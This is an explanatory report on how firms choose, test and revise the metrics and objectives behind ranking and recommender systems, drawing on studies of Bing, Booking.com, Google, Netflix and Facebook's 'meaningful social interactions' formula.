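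Some users ranked those priorities the other way round, because they already knew their favourite places and wanted the app to find new ones. Several ignored the exact order of the list, some because they distrusted the top positions. One said that most bad suggestions were easy to skip, but that a particular food made them feel too sick to eat at all. An average click rate does not measure that difference. The two product managers talked more about balancing the interests of users, merchants and the platform, while engineers kept to quantities they could count, such as how often less popular items appeared. There were only ten practitioners, all from one company, so this only suggests a split between job roles. Several of the researchers had working relationships with such platforms, which helped them to recruit.

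### What gets lost between managers and engineers

A target can also go wrong because the people who build the model never learn what it is for. *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, draws on interviews with data scientists and engineers. According to TechSpot, RAND interviewed 65 people, each with at least five years' experience. The most common cause of failure they gave was that people misunderstood, or failed to communicate, the problem the project was meant to solve.

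ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* relays an example from the RAND report in which business leaders ask for an algorithm to set a product's price. They need the price with "the greatest profit margin", but the data scientists lack that context and may build a system that maximises the number of items sold. In the earlier pricing example, such a system would choose the lower price and give up £20 of profit. "The greatest profit margin" is also ambiguous, because the margin on each item keeps growing as the price rises, whatever happens to sales. A data scientist who took the phrase literally could price the product out of the market. The leaders presumably want the highest total profit, but someone has to tell the data scientists that.

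RAND's interviewees all built models, in industry or in universities, so the report lacks executives' accounts of these misunderstandings. It also repeats an estimate from other research that as many as 80 per cent of AI projects fail. That estimate covers failures from every cause, including poor infrastructure, so it does not show how often firms choose a bad objective. Interviews about failure also tend to miss systems that reliably raise the wrong metric, because these look like successes to the firm and their builders have no reason to bring them up.

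Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran (2024) observed both developers and the staff they built tools for during four years of fieldwork at a multinational fashion company. Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* (2025) summarises the two projects they compared. The first, a tool for distributing stock among shops, succeeded. About ten allocation specialists did this work in much the same way, under one boss, and they thought the tool would help them. The second, by the same developers, was meant to raise "retail productivity", which the firm defined as sales divided by payroll costs. It failed. Knowledge of running shops was spread among nearly 200 store managers, who answered to different finance and district managers. Many of them considered the ratio peripheral to running a store well, and each store had different customers and staff.

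A ratio like this can also mislead. Suppose a shop sells £100,000 of clothes a month with a payroll of £20,000, a ratio of 5. It cuts the payroll to £15,000, service suffers, and sales fall to £84,000. The ratio rises to 5.6, but if half of each sale is left after paying for the clothes, the shop has lost £8,000 to save £5,000. A store manager would probably foresee this, so it makes sense to ask one, but the developers had no authority to make store managers answer and no obvious group of them to ask. The comparison covers only two projects, so it cannot show which of their differences mattered most.

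Elsewhere, developers have given experts a narrow role from the start. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022), in *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, interviewed 68 developers building AI for settings with few resources. The developers tended to treat specialists such as farmers and radiologists as data collectors, and blamed them when the data were poor. *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, a two-year study of a hiring system at a large international organisation, describes developers who set out to get the experts "out the loop". In other teams, experts are scarce. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, spent 12 weeks with a team building a teaching chatbot, which devised substitutes for missing data and limited expert input.

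### Revising the KPI

Managers also reconsider the higher-level business metrics that models are meant to serve. *The Future of Strategic Measurement* (Schrage, Kiron and colleagues, 2024) reports a spring 2023 survey of 3,043 people in more than 25 industries. About 60 per cent said their organisations needed better KPIs, and 34 per cent said they were using AI to create new ones.

One of their examples is the furniture retailer Wayfair, which used to count every lost sale of a product as a loss to the company. Its data showed that in 50 to 60 per cent of these cases the customer had bought something else in the same category. If a price rise stops 100 customers from buying one sofa and 55 of them buy another from Wayfair, the old KPI records 100 lost sales and a category-wide KPI records 45. A pricing team that used the old figure would be too reluctant to raise prices. Wayfair now calculates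 both KPIs.

Software can also suggest a KPI. Avinash Kaushik, a former Google analytics director, describes a marketing campaign that was failing when nobody could work out why. The team ran a classification tree, which sorts cases by the factors that best separate one outcome from another. It identified the share of adverts that people saw and heard in full, a measure the team had not thought essential. A classification tree needs an outcome to sort by, so somebody had already decided what counted as a successful campaign, although Kaushik presents this as letting the algorithm find the patterns.

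Schrage and colleagues argue that firms should hold people accountable for the quality of a KPI as well as for performance against it. That is sensible, but their survey is weak evidence that firms should use AI to do this. The consultancy BCG sponsored the study and employed three of its five authors, one of whom co-led its AI business in North America. Nine in ten managers whose firms created KPIs with AI said that their KPIs had improved, but they were judging their own projects. Of these managers, 34 per cent reported greater financial benefit, against 11 per cent of other respondents, but good management may explain both the use of AI and the benefit. These figures don't show who in a firm is allowed to change a KPI.

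### Who owns the result

The table below shows who decides what. The middle column follows the studies fairly closely, while the right-hand column is partly inferred from their cases.

| Role | What it decides | What people in the role often cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Executive | The broad goal and the budget | How many substitutions separate the goal from the model's target |
| Product or project manager | The request to the data scientists, and the balance between competing aims | Whether the firm's data can support the request |
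| Business analyst | Working definitions and cut-offs, such as a credit score of 500 | Whether a model can learn the cut-off, and whom it shuts out |
| Data scientist or engineer | The target variable, the training data and the minimum accuracy | Business context that the request left out, and how much a bad result bothers a user |
| Domain expert, such as a vet or store manager | Whether a label makes sense, if anyone asks | What the firm will do with the predictions |
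| Client, such as a car dealer | Whether to share data on outcomes | How missing data change the target |
| User, or person whom the model scores | Nothing directly, though their behaviour becomes data | The formula, and whether a merchant paid for a high position |

No one person chose CarCorp's final target. The project manager wanted to keep dealers as customers, the analysts supplied the cut-off, the dealers withheld data that would have made the cut-off unnecessary, and the data science team passed up data that might have made it work. In Guerdan and colleagues' interviews, targets similarly change because a model predicts badly or a colleague objects. Together, these accounts are good evidence that objectives can emerge from many small choices.

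It is harder to tell whether such an objective also lacks an owner. CarCorp's data scientists reported to a chief technology officer, who could presumably have insisted on a different target or paid for the missing data. But a fieldworker can observe little about authority that nobody uses. A manager can have the power to change an objective and never consider using it, because each revision is presented as a technical fix rather than a decision about what the firm wants. Proposals to name an owner for each objective address this problem.

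Some objectives have a clear owner. The fashion company's allocation specialists had one boss, and nobody disputed their authority over their task. At the largest platforms, chief executives have at times set targets themselves. Objectives may lack a clear owner more often in internal projects like CarCorp's than in the main ranking system of a company that depends on it.

Researchers could find out who chooses a system's target by separately asking everyone involved who could change it tomorrow, then comparing the answers. Most of these studies included only some of those people. RAND and Guerdan and colleagues spoke to people who build models, and Schrage and colleagues spoke to managers. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) comes closer, as it reports interviews with the six people most involved in one machine-learning system, from the director of the body that requested it to the engineers.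 But that system is in the public sector, where nobody has to weigh users against profit.

Interviews also rely on memory, and people tend to recall a messy choice as more orderly than it was. Access may distort the findings more, because a firm that knowingly profits at its users' expense has little reason to let a fieldworker in. Fieldwork is therefore likely to understate how common deliberate choices to put the firm first are, relative to honest mistakes of measurement.

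## How companies test their metrics: evidence from A/B tests

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, ran an experiment in which a bug gave some users very poor results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, report that distinct queries per user rose by over 10 per cent and revenue per user by over 30 per cent. By these figures, the bug appeared to greatly advance the two main long-term goals of Bing's top executives, which were a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search.

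People who don't find what they want search again. When the ordinary results get worse, the adverts beside them become more useful by comparison and attract more clicks. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and takes more money at first, but then loses customers.

Everyone already knew which version was better, which is unusual for an A/B test, so this experiment tested the metrics instead of the product, and the metrics failed. A firm can do the same on purpose by making a product slightly worse for a few users and checking that its decision metric falls. The travel site Booking.com did something similar when it slowed its service to measure the effect of delay. Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez report in *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (2019) that increasing the delay by about 30 per cent reduced the conversion rate, the share of visitors who book, by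 about 0.5 per cent.

### Why Bing chose sessions per user

Bing could not see its rivals' queries during a test, so it concentrated on its own. Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly total into three parts:

distinct queries = users × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Applying the split to invented numbers shows how a bad change can raise the total before lowering it.

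| | Users | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal results | 1,000 | 10 | 2.0 | 20,000 |
| Poor results, first month | 1,000 | 10 | 2.2 | 22,000 |
| Poor results, once people start going elsewhere | 1,000 | 8 | 2.2 | 17,600 |

Experimenters decide how many people go into each group, so the number of users cannot be used to judge a test. A fall in queries per session may mean that people found their answer sooner or that they gave up, so Bing wants fewer queries only when the search succeeds. The remaining measure, sessions per user, should rise when satisfied people come back more often, and it became a key component of Bing's decision metric.

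Kohavi and colleagues advise against judging search experiments by revenue per user unless the team adds other constraints. Bing aims to raise revenue without reducing guardrail metrics such as sessions per user. Microsoft did use revenue per user alone to choose between six designs of a "find a home" box on its property site, and the winning design raised revenue by almost 10 per cent. Revenue was a more reasonable choice there because the box existed to send visitors to partner sites for a fee.

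Sessions per user also depends on the assumption that a better search engine will eventually attract more users, which no A/B test of existing users can confirm. Good metrics of this kind are also hard to change. Only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved their target metric. For several of Bing's key metrics, running a test for longer did not narrow the margin of error on the percentage change.

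### When a more accurate model brings no more bookings

Before an A/B test, engineers usually measure a new model's accuracy on past data. Booking.com compared gains in that accuracy with changes in conversion when the new model went live. Data Science Central's *Surprise*, a summary of Bernardi and colleagues' paper, gives the correlation as −0.1, which suggests that gains in accuracy barely predicted a new model's effect on bookings.

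The evidence is weaker than it sounds because the company had only 23 comparisons. With so few, a measured correlation of −0.1 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.3. Most of the new models were also more accurate than the old ones, and having few bad models in the sample makes any relationship harder to detect. Accuracy may still be useful. Bernardi and colleagues found that machine-learning projects tended to bring Booking.com more value than its other successful projects. It is unclear why further improvements to a working model so often added nothing.

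They offer four explanations for why a better model may not improve business results. The old model may already have captured all the value available. The old and new models may agree about nearly all users, so the change can affect few of them. Customers may find very accurate predictions unsettling. Or the new model may be better at predicting a proxy that no longer leads to the business goal. For example, one model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one on the screen. People clicked, presumably to compare them, but so many similar options overwhelmed them, and conversion fell.

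When two models mostly agree, a test on all users can easily miss the difference between them. If they differ for only 5 per cent of users, a 2 per cent gain among those users is a gain of only 0.1 per cent overall. Booking.com therefore compares models only on users for whom they disagree. It can also add a group for whom the model never runs, to measure the benefit of the predictions separately from the harm of making users wait for them.

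Metrics can also mislead because they cover too small a part of the product. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Jugovac, 2019) describes a new algorithm for Google News that raised the click-through rate on recommendations by around 30 per cent among fairly active users. But those clicks came from other parts of the page, so total clicks did not rise. Metrics can understate a benefit, too. A new ranking method at eBay raised clicks by only about 3 per cent but revenue by 6 per cent.

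Some firms use a quicker live comparison called interleaving. *How well do offline metrics predict online performance of product ranking models*, from Amazon, describes merging the lists from two ranking models and showing everyone the combined list. A firm can then see which model's items attract more clicks or purchases, but not which model keeps customers for longer, because every customer has seen both.

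### Google's experiments with adverts

An A/B test of a week or two also misses slow changes in users' habits. Google's search-advertising team wanted to know whether people who see many poor adverts learn to ignore adverts (ads blindness). According to Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, running the test for longer does not answer this. Extra adverts immediately change the number of clicks, and the size of that effect varies with the season and with other updates to the system. These variations can easily be larger than the slow change in habits.

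They solved this by showing both groups the same page again at the end of the experiment. Any remaining difference in behaviour must then come from what the groups saw earlier. Suppose one group has had the usual adverts for three months and another has had more of them. When both groups are shown the usual page, the first clicks on 5.0 per cent of adverts and the second on 4.7 per cent. The extra adverts have made people 6 per cent less willing to click. They also compared the groups in a similar way before the experiment, to check that the groups started out alike.

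This design gives no results until the end, so the team added a second experiment. Each day it drew a new random group from a large pool of users who normally saw the usual page, and gave them the extra adverts for that day only. On day 60, for example, people with 60 days' experience of the extra adverts and people with none were looking at the same version. The difference in their clicking showed how far habits had changed. Google repeated the comparison daily to trace the change over time. (It actually tracked cookies, small files that identify a browser, and not people.)

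For ten changes to the number or ranking of adverts, willingness to click moved towards a new stable level along roughly the same kind of curve:

change after t days = final change × (1 − e^(−kt))

Here k is the learning rate, which was similar in all ten cases. A firm that knows this rate can forecast the final effect from an early reading. If half of the change happens within 30 days, a 2 per cent fall by day 30 implies a final fall of about 4 per cent.

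Hohnhold and O'Brien report in *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) that these changes depended mainly on the quality of the adverts people had already seen or clicked, meaning the relevance of the advert and the quality of the page it leads to. Google can measure both in a short test, so the team built a model that uses them to predict the long-term effect, and based a new decision metric on it. In 2011 Google changed its advertising auction to account for the long-term effect of showing each advert. It also cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about 50 per cent over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

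Showing fewer adverts can bring in more money if users' clicking habits change enough. Suppose extra adverts raise revenue by 10 per cent in the first week, but users eventually become 12 per cent less willing to click. A company relying on a two-week test would choose the extra adverts, but its revenue would end up at 1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968 of its original level, a loss of about 3 per cent.

These are the company's own accounts of a success. Each study took about three months, so even Google had few examples to build its model from, and the effects of changes to the page's design proved much harder to predict. Other firms face the same trade-off. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) say that engagement and revenue often conflict, and they designed experiments to track how members' behaviour changed over time with different adverts.

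### From clicks to watch time and surveys

YouTube changed its metric because clicks did not show whether people liked what they had opened. One measure it has used, which Jannach and Jugovac call a "long" click-through rate, counts a click only if the viewer watches a certain fraction of the video. Suppose YouTube shows two videos 100 times each. The one with a misleading title gets 12 clicks but only 3 long ones, while the other gets 8 clicks and 6 long ones. The misleading video would rank first by ordinary click-through rate but second by the long version.

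The 2012 switch to a mix of clicks and watching time went further, because longer views then counted for more. A team that used clicks as its decision metric would have cancelled the change when clicks initially fell, before retention improved. But watching time favours long videos over short ones that serve the viewer equally well. YouTube later added satisfaction surveys, which ask viewers for their opinion of a video instead of inferring it from how long they watched.

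Few viewers answer surveys, so a platform that wants to rank by satisfaction usually trains a model on the answers it has. The model predicts how each user would answer about each item, and the prediction becomes another term in the ranking score. This brings the target closer to the goal, but the people who answer may not be typical. Suppose 500 of a video's 1,000 viewers liked it. If 4 per cent of the viewers who liked it respond and 2 per cent of the rest do, the platform receives 20 favourable answers and 10 unfavourable ones, and estimates satisfaction at 67 per cent instead of 50. The order of the videos might not change if the bias is the same for all of them, but if it is larger for some kinds of video, those videos would gain an unfair advantage.

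Cunningham and colleagues group surveys and judgements of quality together as "non-engagement signals" and argue that platforms could get much more out of them. Their clearest evidence that such signals can benefit a platform is Facebook's two-year experiment with fewer quality terms, in which an early gain in activity turned into a loss. This is one result from one platform, and it doesn't show which quality terms mattered. But it does show that a firm can carefully test the removal of a useful signal and still wrongly conclude that removing it was right, if the test ends before the loss appears.

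### Checking a proxy against past experiments

Firms cannot wait two years for every decision, and measuring retention over a shorter period takes enormous numbers of users. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, writes that most changes to Netflix-style subscription services have effects on retention that only very large experiments can detect. (A "north star" is the measure of business success that a firm ultimately cares about.) The standard formula for the size of a test shows why:

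users per group = 2 × variance × (z + 0.84)² ÷ effect²

The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, and z is the cut-off for a significant result, often 1.645. If 98 per cent of subscribers normally stay, the variance is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196. Detecting a rise of 0.1 percentage points then takes about 242,000 users in each group, and a rise of 0.01 points takes about 24 million.

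So a team looks for a faster proxy, such as viewing hours. An easy check is whether subscribers who watch more are more likely to stay. They nearly always are, but this doesn't show that getting people to watch more will make them stay. Suppose half of the subscribers are film fans who watch 20 hours a week and renew 95 per cent of the time. The others watch 5 hours and renew 75 per cent of the time. Across all subscribers, each extra hour goes with a renewal rate about 1.3 percentage points higher. But the fans both watch more and renew more because they love films. Autoplay could add an hour to everybody's viewing without turning anyone into a fan, so retention may not change at all.

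Past A/B tests provide better evidence, because chance decided who got each change. The check has five steps:

1. Collect past tests that measured both the proxy and the long-term outcome.
2. In each test, calculate the effect on both measures. Each test then supplies one point on a graph.
3. Estimate how much of the pattern in those points comes from chance, and remove it.
4. See whether the changes that truly raised the proxy also tended to raise the outcome.
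5. Try the resulting rule on tests that played no part in the calculation.

The correction in step 3 matters because both measurements in a test come from the same people. If the treatment group happens to include more film fans, viewing and retention will both look higher, even when the change did nothing. These shared errors make a bad proxy look good. The errors simply add to the true effects:

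covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of chance errors

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, and dividing it by their standard deviations gives the correlation. An analyst can estimate the part of the covariance due to chance from the variation between users within each test, then subtract it. In this invented example, subtracting it reverses the conclusion.

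| | Measured | Due to chance | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of effects on viewing | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance of effects on retention | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Covariance | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Correlation | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

Without the correction, viewing hours look like a moderately good proxy. In fact, changes that increase viewing tend to reduce retention slightly.

In step 5, similar tests should stay together on one side of the split. If one of two nearly identical experiments is used to build a rule and the other to check it, the rule will seem more accurate than it is. Hohnhold and colleagues faced this problem when they modelled Google's few long studies, several of which tested similar ideas.

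### Choosing between proxies

A proxy also has to be precise enough to give a clear answer in the next test. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine both requirements in one formula:

proxy quality = true correlation ÷ √(1 + noise ÷ signal)

The true correlation is between effects on the proxy and effects on the long-term outcome, after the correction for chance. Noise is the variance of the proxy's chance error in the planned test, and signal is the variance of its true effects across tests. More users mean less noise, so the best proxy depends on the size of the test. Suppose a firm is choosing between two:

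| | True correlation | Noise ÷ signal, small test | Quality, small test | Quality, test 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days active | 0.9 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Hours viewed | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

In the small test, hours viewed is the better guide even though it is less closely related to the goal than days active. The firm should use days active in the large test.

Tripuraneni and colleagues also combine several proxies into one, using a method from finance. A firm gains little by giving large weights to two proxies that carry the same information, just as an investor gains little by holding two shares that always rise and fall together. On 307 tests of a commercial recommender, their combined proxies compared favourably with several alternatives.

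Sometimes a test measures retention as well as the proxy, but imprecisely, and the two disagree. Chou proposes a weighted average whose weights are approximately proportional to

(Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ

where Σ holds the variances and covariances of the true effects, Ω those of the differences between individual users, and n is the number of users per group. Γ is the covariance of each metric's true effects with those on the north star. As n grows, the term with Ω shrinks towards zero and all the weight moves to the north star. With the settings that Chou uses for a simulation, the formula gives these weights:

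| Users per group | Weight on the proxy | Weight on the north star |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 21% | 79% |
| 100,000 | 2% | 98% |

In these settings, true effects on the proxy are typically ten times as large as those on the north star, so at 10,000 users the proxy still influences the decision more than the north star does. The better a firm's proxy is, the more tests it should run and the smaller each test should be.

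All of this assumes that the next change will resemble the earlier ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues call this assumption strong, although they found no significant evidence against it in their own collection of tests. It is most doubtful for a new kind of feature. For example, past tests of small changes to the order of films are little help in predicting what will happen when a service first introduces autoplay. Goodhart's law is another reason to recheck any proxy that teams have pursued for years.

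Firms with few past experiments can instead use a surrogate index. Analysts use the records of earlier customers to predict the long-term outcome from several short-term ones, then apply the prediction to both groups in a new test. Suppose an extra hour of viewing predicts 0.4 points more retention and an extra title watched predicts 1 point more. A change that adds 0.5 hours but reduces the number of titles by 0.2 has a predicted effect of 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, although it would look like an improvement if the firm measured only viewing time.

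The method works only if the change affects the long-term outcome entirely through the short-term measures in the index. Hiding the "cancel" button would break this condition, because it keeps subscribers without altering what they watch. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) warns that an index with too few measures may miss part of the effect and give a biased answer. It recommends measures that respond strongly to the change and cover different aspects of users' behaviour. The current value of the long-term outcome can be one of them.

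### Netflix's reward signals

Netflix also uses long-term proxies to train its models. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender based on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The recommender reads a member's viewing history as text and ranks the whole catalogue. It is meant to maximise long-term value to the member, which Li and colleagues describe as a proxy for satisfaction and retention. They worry that a model trained only on what people did next might recommend too much binge-watching and too little that is new to the viewer.

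To prevent this, separate reward models give each past event a weight. Events historically associated with members returning, exploring more of the catalogue or staying engaged receive larger weights. During training, the penalty for a wrong prediction grows with the event's weight. If a first film in an unfamiliar genre has a weight of 2 and the sixth episode of a binge has a weight of 0.5, an error on the film is penalised four times as much as the same error on the episode. The model still trains on the same member behaviour, but it learns more from the parts that Netflix values.

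Other rewards serve the business. They shift recommendations between films, games, live events and podcasts, and between new releases and older titles. A single number for each event thus combines what may be good for the member with what Netflix wants to promote. If games receive a larger weight, the person who sets the rewards knows whether that is because members enjoy them or because the company needs an audience for them, but an engineer who sees only the weights can't tell.

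Netflix tested GenRec for four weeks on about 10 per cent of its traffic. The core metric rose by 0.006 per cent, a statistically significant gain over a system that engineers had refined for years. On past data, GenRec's ranking score had improved by about 1.6 per cent with roughly a fortieth of the usual labelled training examples. The test compared complete systems, so it doesn't show how much the reward signals contributed. The satisfaction rewards rely on how strongly an event correlates with later outcomes. If that correlation reflects only differences between members, it has the same weakness as in the film fans example. Measuring the long-term metrics in a live test is a useful check for this weakness.

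### Retention and the interests of users

In most of these methods, every proxy must ultimately predict retention, return visits or revenue. Retention is a better measure than clicks because people can leave a service that disappoints them. But retention is the firm's goal, and it measures the user's interest well only in some circumstances. Some people stay because they forget to cancel, and some leave because the service worked, as when a dating site finds them a partner.

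Netflix researchers acknowledge part of this gap. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) modelled the choices of two million American members. They estimate that replacing the current recommender with one that suggests the most popular titles would cut engagement by 12 per cent, and that returning to an older personalised method would cut it by 4 per cent. They treat engagement and variety of viewing as strong proxies for value to the firm. They argue that better retention should also reflect some benefit to members, but decline to make precise claims about how much.

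*MTRec* (2025) is less careful about the difference. It notes that a person may click on a headline and regret reading the article, and aims to train recommenders on users' private satisfaction. Its method assumes that people act to maximise their total satisfaction over time, and infers from their behaviour the rewards that would explain it. The paper concedes that these rewards are almost impossible to check directly, because nobody has recorded what users felt. In a seven-day test on a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users, average viewing time rose by about 7 per cent, which the paper presents as proof of better recommendations.

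The figure is equally consistent with users being better off or worse off. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive viewing, an app's users might view 9 items per visit and gain a net benefit of 6. A 7 per cent increase would take them to 9.63 items. The benefit would rise to about 7.3 if the extra viewing came from content that held their considered interest for longer, but fall to about 5.4 if it came from content that was harder to stop watching. Asking a random sample of both groups whether the time was well spent would have tested satisfaction more directly. Even direct approval can mislead, as OpenAI found when favourable A/B results supported a ChatGPT update that it soon withdrew.

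Long-run metrics also protect users only as far as users react. Google found that people responded to poor adverts strongly enough that showing fewer adverts was profitable. On Facebook, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) ran an outside experiment that hid 82 per cent of adverts, and time on the platform rose by only 6 per cent. People may hardly mind the adverts, or they may mind but have nowhere else to find their friends. Time on the platform would be the same in either case, and so would the firm's incentive to keep the adverts.

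An A/B test on users also does not measure effects on anyone else. Hohnhold and colleagues point out that their method cannot capture how advertisers and publishers react. This is a problem for testing any ranking change that rewards a new kind of content. Publishers have little reason to change what they produce while only 1 per cent of users have the new ranking. They have a strong reason to after the full launch, but by then the platform has no unaffected group for comparison, because even users who keep the old ranking will see the publishers' new material.

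## Who decided at Meta, Google and Amazon: leaked and court documents

In January 2018, Facebook began to favour posts that it expected to draw comments and reshares, and publishers and political parties adapted. Outsiders know far more about this decision than about most such decisions, because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, passed internal documents to American regulators and Congress in 2021, the year the company renamed itself Meta. Lawsuits have since made public more of Meta's records and some of Google's.

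### Falling activity in 2017

People commented, liked and reshared less on Facebook throughout 2017. They had also been writing fewer original posts for years, and nothing the company tried had reversed that. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz based on the leaked documents, reports that staff feared users might eventually leave altogether.

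Facebook never established the cause. Its teams' best guess was that video and other professional material had crowded out posts by friends. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes a May 2018 presentation in which an employee blamed ranking itself. Ranking hides dull posts by distant acquaintances, so users lose nothing by adding them as friends, and the employee argued that this discourages people from sharing anything personal. Colleagues disagreed in the comments, and the employee accepted that usage drops immediately wherever Facebook turns ranking off.

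In public, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg gave a different reason for the change, citing research suggesting that passively watching video was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. Product managers were to aim for more interaction between friends and family instead of relevant content. He expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall. An internal training video gave staff both reasons: the company had an ethical duty to act, and people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

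### A month to set the weights

Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. It used MSI both as the News Feed team's goal and to shape the ranking, so one formula covered several of the layers that other firms keep separate. According to an internal note from December 2017, described in Metz's CNN article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the team had a little over a month to decide how much a like should count relative to a comment.

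The team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also used experiments that gave some people a few more likes or comments than usual, to predict how many extra original posts they would write as a result. It settled on these values for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
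| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

(Hagey and Horwitz give different values for event replies.) Text counted as significant if it had at least five distinct "tokens", which are roughly words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

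A long comment from a stranger was therefore worth 30 × 0.3 = 9 points. If one post gets 100 likes from friends, which count in full, and another starts a quarrel of 40 long comments between strangers, the first scores 100 points and the second 360. Forty long comments expressing sympathy between strangers would also score 360.

The research behind the weights had a similar gap. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told CNN that the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. A comment that encourages its recipient to post again also doesn't necessarily improve anyone else's feed. Facebook replied that MSI came from a significant amount of research and that it had tested three versions of different strengths before the launch. It denied that MSI was a "sea change", saying its ranking already used likes, comments and shares.

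### What staff found after the launch

The change worked by the company's main measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz say that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Metz, citing an internal note from November 2019, reports that MSI had increased revenue and the time people spent looking at their feeds. Both accounts could be true if people read their feeds for longer and did less elsewhere on Facebook, or if the effect changed during the year.

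In repeated surveys that summer, however, many users said their feeds had got worse. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that the most divisive material was spreading furthest. One BuzzFeed list about things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher found in November that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. Upsetting stories may attract both clicks and angry comments under any formula, so this doesn't prove that the ranking was responsible.

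Political parties also told Facebook that they had adapted to the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had moved its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement, and Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Hagey and Horwitz also report an outside firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent over 15 months. But those months began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the new ranking, so the figure is weak evidence of MSI's effect. Parties may also find it convenient to blame a formula for their own attacks. Their accounts are still useful evidence of how producers respond to a new objective, and Facebook could not have learned this from tests on a subset of users.

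Facebook adjusted its meaningful social interactions (MSI) objective fairly quickly where it reduced usage. In April 2018 the company found that MSI was reducing its daily users on Android phones in India. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it would balance MSI with more video. Facebook took longer to change the formula in response to complaints about anger and misinformation.

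### The term for downstream reshares

One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post's rank if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A post could therefore rise in Anna's feed because of predicted comments and shares by her friends' friends, even if Anna had little interest in it.

Facebook's researchers had found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In spring 2020 the company removed the downstream term for civic and health information, after early tests showed that this reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other content. According to her April 2020 memo, he was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was a "material tradeoff" with MSI.

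The memo is good evidence that Zuckerberg controlled the objective, since Stepanov could propose a change but Zuckerberg set the condition for making it. It also suggests how MSI's role had changed. Zuckerberg had introduced MSI as a measure of what was good for users, and had expected some engagement to fall. Two years later, it was the engagement measure that a proposed safety fix was not allowed to reduce.

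The limit to civic and health posts mattered most outside the United States. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal note from a Facebook team that worked on violence, warns that the model for identifying civic content missed much of it in many at-risk countries. Removing the term for all content would avoid this problem, because posts would not have to be classified by topic. The team planned a month-long test of that change and two others, one slowing fast-moving reshares and one demoting posts that had been reshared more than once in a chain. It would judge all three by their effects on misinformation, inflammatory content, MSI and the number of visits.

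Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had an integrity team for this reason. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts, because, Backstrom said, the disadvantages of engagement measures outweighed the benefits for such topics. Andy Stone, a spokesman, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, but Facebook's own staff had claimed much less than that.

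### The weight on "angry"

A Facebook staff member asked whether giving reactions five times the weight of likes would fill feeds with controversial posts. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post report, says that Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing "angry" reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

Facebook cut the weight on "angry" to 1.5 and then planned to cut it to 0 from about October 2020. Metz quotes a proposal from July 2020 in which the team chose between 0 and 0.5 after asking the communications department which would be easier to defend in public. After the weight went to 0, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity did not fall. The trade-off that staff had argued about for years therefore did not exist for this weight. This result does not show whether Facebook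 could also have removed the downstream term without reducing activity.

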